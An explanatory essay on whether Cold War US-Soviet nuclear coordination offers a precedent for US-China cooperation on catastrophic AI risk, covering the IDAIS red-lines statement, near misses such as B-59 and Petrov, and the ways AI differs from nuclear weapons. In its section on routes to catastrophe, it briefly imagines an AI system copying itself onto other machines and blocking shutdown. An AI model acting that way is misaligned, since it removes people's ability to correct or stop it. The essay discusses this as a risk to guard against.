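# US-China cooperation on catastrophic AI risk and the Cold War nuclear precedent

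## The argument from the Cold War and the background to it

In March 2024, about two dozen AI scientists and policy experts, roughly half of them from China, signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. They compared the danger from AI with that of nuclear war, writing that at the worst of the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity "again needs to coordinate" against a catastrophe that a new technology could cause. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023.

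The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from soon after the Second World War until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Each side built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, but neither used them. The rivals that matter most for AI are the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at any time). Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or worse, through misuse, war or loss of human control.

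The statement carries weight largely because of who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The list of signatories on the organisers' site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also includes Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance. Two of the Chinese signatories came from companies that build AI models. Zhang Peng headed Zhipu AI, and Li Hang headed research at ByteDance. The Western signatories come almost entirely from universities and non-profit groups, and nobody on the list is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

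*AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (Silicon UK, 2024) reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and signatory, found "remarkable agreement" at the meeting. People who attend a meeting about extreme AI risk mostly take the risk seriously already, so his remark is stronger evidence of agreement across nationalities within this group than of agreement among AI scientists in general.

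Besides talks, the signatories wanted each country to start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the specialised chips, and the calculations done on them, that train and run AI models). Registration would let a government see the most advanced systems inside its borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt matching rules to enforce a set of "red lines", things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. International auditors would assess each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

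No treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union made trade depend on an outside audit. The closest Cold War parallel is the international inspection of civilian nuclear material, which both superpowers supported and which applied mainly to other countries. So "coordination" in the statement could mean anything from scientists exchanging information to something close to a world regulator.

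### Two claims in one comparison

The comparison combines the historical claim that coordination helped avert nuclear war with the claim that the same kind of coordination can avert an AI catastrophe. The second claim goes beyond the signatories' statement that humanity *needs* to coordinate, but that statement is useful as advice only if coordination would work, and they also wrote that joint research and a prudent international regime "could mitigate most of the risks from AI".

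For the historical claim to be true, nuclear war had to be a real possibility, and the two sides had to coordinate in ways that changed what they did. Those changes also had to make war less likely than fear of retaliation, ordinary caution and luck would have made it anyway. This last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the hotline, and the absence of a nuclear war is consistent with very different histories, including one in which both sides ran an enormous risk and were lucky.

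The word "helped" makes the claim easier to support. Coordination only has to have made peace more likely, not to have been its main cause or to have settled any particular crisis. But "scientific and governmental" combines contact between private scientists with agreements between states, and these may have had quite unequal effects. A historian could credit the agreements and think the scientists' meetings mattered little, or think the meetings led to the agreements.

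The claim about AI depends on a different set of facts. Each government has to fear something that the other's restraint would make less likely. The two have to agree on something that each can observe, or at least something that neither gains much by faking. The danger has to come from few enough sources that a deal between two governments covers most of it, and they have to reach that deal before the danger arrives.

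Cooperation also requires both governments to want it. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also declared AI valuable for global competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

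A view about what kept the nuclear peace does not settle whether the US and China should coordinate on AI. Someone can credit deterrence and luck and still favour a hotline for AI accidents, or credit the Cold War treaties and still think that AI is too easy to copy and hide for treaties to work on it. But the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads aimed at each other and still found some agreements worth keeping, so hostility between Washington and Beijing is not by itself a reason to give up on coordination. This evidence applies better to some kinds of coordination than to others, because a hotline needs only two parties willing to answer it, whereas a limit on missiles also requires a way to count them.

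### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

The signatories traced the risk to "misuse and loss of control", but the main thing Americans and Soviets feared from each other was war. War is a possible route to AI catastrophe too, so there are three routes to consider.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do great harm. A terrorist cell with little training in biology might get step-by-step help from a model to make and release a contagious virus. Open-weight models make this harder to prevent because their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model. IDAIS also emphasised misuse at a later meeting in London. The declaration signed there called on states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

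War between states is the route to AI catastrophe most like the nuclear one. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, an AI system that reads radar and satellite data could wrongly report a missile launch, and commanders with minutes to decide could fire first. Both governments have at least acknowledged this kind of danger. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's official name for all artificial intelligence since September 2026 and does not imply AI that surpasses humans.

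Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. For example, a company might put an AI system in charge of its research computers, and the system might pursue a goal its makers never intended, copy itself onto machines elsewhere and block every attempt to shut it down. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is to end in catastrophe. ABC News cited a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who saw a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, and the analysts it interviewed disagreed on the odds.

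Loss of control over an AI system threatens both countries, whether the system was built in Shenzhen or San Francisco, because nobody is directing it. A contagious virus made with AI also threatens both, because it spreads across borders whatever its makers intended.

Cyberattacks are a harder case for cooperation because attackers choose their targets, and a government may tolerate or even sponsor attacks on its rival. In the same interview, Bessent pointed to "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and concluded that American labs had to keep their technological lead. Facing the same type of threat can evidently lead a government to compete as easily as to cooperate.

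The US and China have mixed interests when it comes to war. Both would suffer badly from one, but each also wants better military AI than the other in case one comes. Washington and Moscow had the same mix of interests for four decades, so the Cold War has the most to teach about AI and war. The US and China share an interest most clearly in preventing loss of control of AI, but the nuclear parallels there are weaker. The closest are accidents with weapons and launches that no leader ordered.

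### US-Soviet nuclear relations, 1945 to 1991

- **1945–1949.** The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed at the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.
- **1950s.** Both countries built hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful, and then missiles that could carry them between continents. In 1957 scientists from both blocs held the first Pugwash Conference, in Canada.
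- **1961–1962.** A crisis over Berlin, and then one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, brought the two countries close to war.
- **1963.** They signed the Hotline Agreement in June and, with Britain, the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August.
- **1968.** They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty along with dozens of other states.
- **1971–1973.** In a period of eased tension they concluded the Accidents Measures Agreement (1971), the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement (all 1972), and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973).
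- **1979–1983.** They signed SALT II in June 1979, but Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December and the US Senate never ratified the treaty. In late 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.
- **1985–1991.** Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985, when the two countries together held around 60,000 warheads. They agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, and signed START I in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

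Every agreement between Washington and Moscow in this outline dates from after the Cuban crisis. For the first thirteen years in which both had nuclear weapons, they avoided nuclear war with almost no formal arrangements. This fits poorly with the signatories' picture of coordination at the Cold War's worst moments. It doesn't refute the historical claim, since the agreements may have made later crises rarer or milder.

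### Kinds of talks and kinds of agreement

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between private experts only, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Participants in Track 1 talks, such as a summit between two presidents, can commit their countries, so they have to be careful what they say. Private experts can't commit their countries, but they can try out an idea without the other side treating it as an offer.

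Unofficial talks matter to governments only if the ideas reach officials, and the Beijing meeting shows one way this can happen. The first day was Track 2. On the second day, the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, which is closer to Track 1.5. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from FAR.AI, the American non-profit that ran the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. This is the hosts' own description, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

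Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons between states that remain rivals. The INF Treaty, for example, required both sides to destroy a whole class of missiles. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a notification, lowers the chance of misreading the other side but does not limit weapons. The Hotline Agreement, for example, gave the two leaders a quick way to ask each other what was going on.

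The two kinds of agreement require different amounts of trust. A country that secretly breaks a limit on weapons may gain a military advantage, so arms control usually needs verification, which is a way for each party to check that the other is complying, such as satellites that can count missile silos. A country gains much less by neglecting a hotline, so rivals can set one up even when they trust each other very little. Non-proliferation has a third aim, which is to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Two rivals can both want this even if they refuse any limits on themselves.

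The same terms apply to AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026), which is a confidence-building measure. In his Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri points out that incident reports only help once something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A shared rule of that kind would be closer to arms control, and each side would want some way to check it. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described is already a rule about weapons, though he mentioned no way to verify it.

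As of December 2026, official talks on AI between the US and China have barely begun. The two governments held a first session in September within their trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and agreed to hold another in November. On 24 November, Caixin still described the second session as due that month. The two governments have not agreed on any limits on how powerful an AI system either country may build.

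## How far coordination explains the absence of nuclear war

Scholars have offered four main explanations for why the Cold War passed without a nuclear war: deterrence, coordination, a norm against using the weapons, and luck. All four can be partly right, so the Beijing signatories' argument depends on how much coordination added to the other three.

### Deterrence, coordination, taboo and luck

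Deterrence means persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make the potential losses so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. By the mid-1960s each superpower could suffer a surprise attack and still destroy the other, which strategists called mutual assured destruction. Deterrence easily explains the peace before the first agreements.

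The case for coordination goes back to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and can therefore bargain over how they arm and communicate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, go further, writing that arms control has "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood and potential severity of armed conflict. Their history of the main treaties shows that the superpowers gave up weapons they thought destabilising, but not how likely war would have been if they had kept them.

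Coordination and deterrence also overlap. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet missile defences, which left each country exposed to the other's retaliation. If deterrence kept the peace, the treaty may have helped.

Nina Tannenwald gave the fullest account of the norm against nuclear use in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which examines wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons and did not. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq in 1991 had nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union and China backed North Vietnam. Tannenwald found that American officials had moral and political objections to nuclear use as well as military ones. But such a norm is better at preventing a deliberate first strike than a launch by a commander who believes the other side has already attacked.

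Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, searched American military records for accidents and argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. A wrongly wired alarm in Wisconsin then sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Benoît Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, adds that governments tend to credit their own management for such escapes and so underrate the remaining danger.

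### Evidence that would tell them apart

It is hard to check whether deterrence worked because, as the scholars Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels write, "it succeeds when nothing happens" (quoted in Fujimoto and Benz). There would also have been no nuclear war if neither government had ever wanted to attack. The political scientist John Mueller thinks this is roughly what happened. In his view, leaders who remembered two world wars did not need nuclear weapons to deter them from a third.

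Individual decisions are more useful evidence than the decades without nuclear war. If deterrence was decisive, leaders' private papers should show them backing down for fear of retaliation. Evidence for the nuclear taboo would be officials refusing to use a weapon they could have used safely. Evidence for coordination would be messages that cleared up a misunderstanding, or rules after which some dangerous practice became rarer. A case counts towards luck if the outcome depended on a detail nobody had planned.

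The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis supports both deterrence and coordination as explanations. Fear of where events were heading gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to settle, and they found terms by exchanging messages. The Soviet missiles left Cuba, the United States promised not to invade, and Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. This is the best evidence for the signatories' claim about coordination at the worst of the Cold War, although the two leaders improvised the settlement without a hotline or any treaty on nuclear weapons.

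### The submarine B-59, October 1962

While Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained, a Soviet submarine captain may have come close to starting a nuclear exchange. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy was hunting them but did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 23 October Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the navy to signal submarines to surface, and the navy dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades as the signal, as Burr and Blanton recount in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002).

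Washington sent Moscow a procedure under which a submarine was to surface on an easterly course after "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The Soviet commanders later said they never received this message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that collects declassified records.

On 27 October American destroyers caught up with B-59. Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio-intercept unit, recalled that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. In Orlov's account, as charges went off around them, Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Mozgovoi published this account in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Burr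 and Blanton note that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes passed 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired their cannon near the boat. Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

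The National Security Archive (2022) finds implicit support for this version in a talk Arkhipov gave in 1997. But Arkhipov did not describe a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one, and Ketov was not aboard the submarine, so the detail about the stairway is second-hand.

No nuclear agreement or communication channel helped in either version of events. The hotline did not exist until 1963, and it would have connected Washington with Moscow, not with a captain out of radio contact. The American notice about surfacing signals was sensible coordination, but it failed because it reached the Soviet Foreign Ministry and not the submarines.

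Ordinary naval signalling worked better. In Orlov's account, B-59 used a sonar signal from the international navigation rules to announce that it was surfacing, and the pursuing ships slowed down. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov recognised the American signals and the submarine signalled back. The threat of retaliation, by contrast, did little to restrain a captain who thought the war had already started.

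How close this came to a wider war is uncertain. Burr and Blanton thought the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with its own nuclear weapons, but they also cited Orlov's view that an accident was more likely than a deliberate launch. On another of the submarines, B-130, a security officer told the captain that arming the nuclear torpedo required permission from headquarters. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, however, Savranskaya (2005) concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led commanders more than once to consider using nuclear weapons.

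### The false alarm of September 1983

By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline and an agreement that covered false alarms. Shortly after midnight on 26 September that year, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

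Physics Today recounts that Petrov later said the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, investigators found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch, and that the program for filtering out such reflections had failed. Petrov's superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

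The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false, and published accounts of that night mention no message to Washington. Petrov had only minutes, and a denial from Washington might not have reassured anyone, since a real attacker would also have denied attacking.

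Petrov's reasoning owed more to deterrence than to any treaty. An opening strike of five missiles made no sense because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads to retaliate with. Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so an alarm from satellites alone would probably not have led straight to a launch. Popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world therefore probably overstate his role.

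Near misses are a biased sample for judging coordination because they include only cases where prevention had already failed. When a rule of conduct stops two ships from getting too close, historians have no incident to write about. But B-59 and the 1983 alarm do show that existing agreements and channels did not reach the people who had to decide.

### Arsenals after the first agreements

The early agreements did not shrink the superpowers' arsenals, so any safety they added came from something else. The table gives approximate warhead totals. The American figures up to 1986 come from declassified government records. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, and some estimates put the 1986 Soviet total closer to 45,000. The 2026 figures are from The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

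| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 | 38,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 54,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | 63,000 |
| 2026 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | over 10,000 |

The combined number of US and Soviet nuclear warheads roughly doubled in the 23 years after the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries could keep adding warheads by fitting several to each missile.

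This is strong evidence that the early treaties did not end the arms race, but weaker evidence that they failed to make war less likely. The chance of a war by mistake depends heavily on how much warning leaders have, who can order a launch and whether the two sides can talk. Having 60,000 warheads instead of 30,000 would mostly have made a war worse once it began.

### Did treaties follow lower tension?

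Sceptics point out that the superpowers tended to sign treaties when relations were already improving. The agreements of the early 1970s, the failure of SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the treaties of the Gorbachev years fit this pattern. The many treaties and few crises of 1972 may therefore both have resulted from the improvement in relations.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons (reported in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). If they are right, the treaty was more a product of the nuclear balance than a cause of stability.

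Defenders of the treaties can accept this and reply that agreements made while relations are good keep old crises from recurring when relations are bad. Their best example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which barred the two navies from aiming guns at each other's passing ships and from shining searchlights on their bridges. Arkhipov had described American forces doing much the same to B-59. The agreement stayed in force after relations worsened, and the two navies were still meeting to review it in the early 1980s.

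Broad promises look less effective. In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, promising to avoid confrontations that could lead to one. Four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces to warn Moscow against sending troops. The case that coordination helped prevent nuclear war is therefore stronger for particular kinds of incident than for crises in general.

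### What survival can show

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that coordination between the superpowers prevented one, so it does not settle these disputes. A simple calculation with made-up risks shows why.

If coordination had no effect and the risk of nuclear war was 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years, about the length of the Cold War, would be 0.99 to the power of 45, or about 64%. If coordination halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance would be 0.995 to the power of 45, or about 80%. Avoiding nuclear war is the likelier result in both cases, and only 1.25 times as likely if coordination worked (80 divided by 64). Someone who started with even odds between the two hypotheses should therefore now be about 56% confident that coordination halved the risk.

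Even this estimate is generous to coordination, because it includes the years before the first agreements. If coordination halved the risk only from 1963 to 1991, the ratio falls to 1.15, and an observer who started at even odds would end at about 54%. That observer would need to see about 580 years of peace with the agreements in place to become 95% confident from the outcome alone.

Survival is stronger evidence that the risk was halved when the starting risk is higher. If the choice is between 5% and 2.5% a year, the likelihood ratio rises to about 3.2. But nobody knows the starting risk, and any estimate depends on disputed judgments about the near misses. The calculation also can't distinguish coordination from anything else that could have halved the risk, since 45 years without nuclear war are just as likely if deterrence halved it as if coordination did.

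The case for coordination must therefore rest on messages or rules that historians can trace to a decision that would otherwise have gone differently. The bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis is a strong example. The US-Soviet rules for ships at sea and scientists' influence on the ABM Treaty are good candidates. These examples make it reasonable to believe that coordination helped, but they do not establish that nuclear war would have happened without it.

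### The expiry of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range weapons, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension its terms allowed. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 during the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine.

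In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, though without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. Trump called this a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty ended (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister then said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, denied that the two sides had any informal understanding, the journalist Alex Raufoglu reported.

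Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, thought an informal arrangement without inspections would add very little predictability, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*.

Liang describes two complaints American officials had about New START. It did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States, or China's growing arsenal. China has just over 600 warheads and refuses to join talks on reductions until Russia and the United States cut their own arsenals. A treaty between two rivals can thus lose its appeal because a third country is building more weapons.

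The Kremlin complained in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

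The expiry supports the sceptics on one point, because the limits lapsed when relations were bad, which is when they would have been most useful. But it does not show that the limits were worthless while they lasted. From 1972, Washington and Moscow replaced or extended their agreements on long-range weapons often enough to keep some restraint in place for most of half a century. Each agreement, however, lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019, while the hotline has lasted longer than any of these agreements.

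## How AI and today's rivalry differ from nuclear weapons and the Cold War

Even if coordination lowered the risk of nuclear war, it might do little to reduce the risks from AI, because the technologies and the rivals are different. Researchers who draw on nuclear history for AI policy mostly accept this but still find the comparison useful.

### What researchers use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language studies, then checked those studies' reference lists. She kept only works that examined an actual nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. This excluded articles that simply dismiss the comparison, so her sample leans towards people who find nuclear history useful.

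The works address four problem areas. Some cover the early years of a powerful technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Others cover security and strategy, such as arms races and deterrence. Many examine international agreements and institutions as possible models, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. A newer group covers domestic safety rules and draws on the regulation of nuclear power plants.

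Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies are very different. Researchers have borrowed concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack their data centres. Researchers have also drawn warnings from it. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bomb, and Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not delay safety work in the belief that secrecy will keep competitors far behind. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so a similar monopoly over AI chips is at least conceivable. Fujimoto and Benz similarly defend their use of the comparison on the grounds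 that AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support the stronger claim that cooperation on AI will work. Nuclear history can provide clear concepts and apt warnings even if every attempt at an AI agreement fails, as the Baruch Plan did. The fact that a nuclear agreement reduced the danger is a reason to expect the same of an AI agreement only if the two cases share whatever made the nuclear agreement work. How similar they must be depends on the agreement. Nuclear inspections work because bombs need a rare material that inspectors can weigh, while a hotline does not depend on any such material.

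### An economic technology in private hands

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue against comparing AI to nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They first argue that AI has broader uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and fission has affected world politics mostly through weapons. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons.

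Limiting AI requires a country to give up more than limiting nuclear weapons does. A country that scraps a hundred warheads loses some military power but no economic output, while one that stops training larger models may also give up new medicines, cheaper software and the profits from both. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, makes the same point and adds that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI would be extremely difficult, because both use the same models, training techniques and hardware.

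Still, rivals have limited technologies with civilian uses before. Long-range rockets also launch satellites, but the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, partly because a missile in a silo no longer looked much like a space rocket on a launch pad. An agreement could also cover only specific uses of AI. For example, a promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon would not hurt the economy. The economic objection is strongest against limits on how capable AI systems may become.

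Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the bomb. More than 60 specialists discussed this difference at a Washington roundtable in February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the roundtable, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Several participants thought that Washington's frequent references to the Manhattan Project hide the fact that the US government is not the main builder of AI and can't manage it through central secrecy.

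Nixon and Brezhnev could promise to limit missiles because their governments owned them. Private firms built the American missiles, but to government orders. Trump and Xi would have to make companies comply with any limit on AI, and would depend on those same companies to learn what the newest systems can do.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that such obstacles are real but "frequently overstated". Because AI began as a commercial technology, its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement without exposing a secret programme. This would help diplomats write an agreement but would do little to make a reluctant company comply with it.

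### Sharp lines and scarce materials

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, while a second-rate AI model is just somewhat less useful than a first-rate one. Non-proliferation relied on the sharp line between having the bomb and not having it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, and the IAEA can specify how much plutonium is cause for concern (8 kilograms). Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, thinks an equivalent figure for compute would be much harder to set, because data and training methods also affect how dangerous a model is.

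A sharp line matters less between two countries that have both crossed it. US-Soviet missile agreements dealt with matters of degree, such as how many launchers each side could have. The lack of a sharp line for AI is therefore a stronger argument against a non-proliferation treaty than against a deal between the United States and China.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI could also have a sharp dividing line if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, gave its first owner a lasting lead. They call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If it happened, AI would be more like the bomb, but agreement might be harder to reach. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's vulnerability to the other. A country that expects a permanent monopoly has no such reason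 to hold back.

Horowitz and Kahn's remaining objection is about materials. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which also has production bottlenecks. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn expect China to catch up eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling as a sign that chips already get past export controls. Moreover, a trained model is software that people can copy without limit, and inspectors would find it far harder to examine than a missile silo.

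By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chips, like nuclear material, are countable, expensive, and supplied through a concentrated chain. Both views can be right because they apply to different stages. Controlling chips gives governments some influence over who trains the next frontier model, but almost none over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

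### Fast change and no Hiroshima

Negotiators spent about two and a half years on the SALT I agreements, and AI companies go through several generations of models in that time. A treaty's limit on compute could also lose its effect without anyone breaking it, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has gaps.

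Perry World House answers that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover military capabilities that will stay in flux for years, not months. This is a fair point about war between states, but it is weaker for the other routes to catastrophe. A terrorist group can download a new open-weight model on the day it comes out, and people could lose control of a system inside the company that built it before any army knew it existed. Some agreements also become outdated faster than others. A limit on compute may need constant revision, while a hotline set up for today's models should work just as well for later ones.

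The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world what an atomic bomb does to a city. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", and that its effects may instead spread gradually, as electricity's did. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) that the public may never fear AI as it came to fear nuclear weapons. Without a shared view of the danger, two governments may not agree that they need to cooperate.

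Hiroshima did not quickly bring cooperation, and the Hotline Agreement came nearly 18 years later. Washington and Moscow agreed that the weapon was terrible but not on what to do about it. Scientists have sometimes restricted their own work before any disaster, as they did with genetic engineering in the 1970s.

### Vermeer's four analogues

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose these four partly because influential people already want to apply the rules for one or another of them to AI. The table gives his comparison, which considers genetic engineering as it stood in 1975.

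| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
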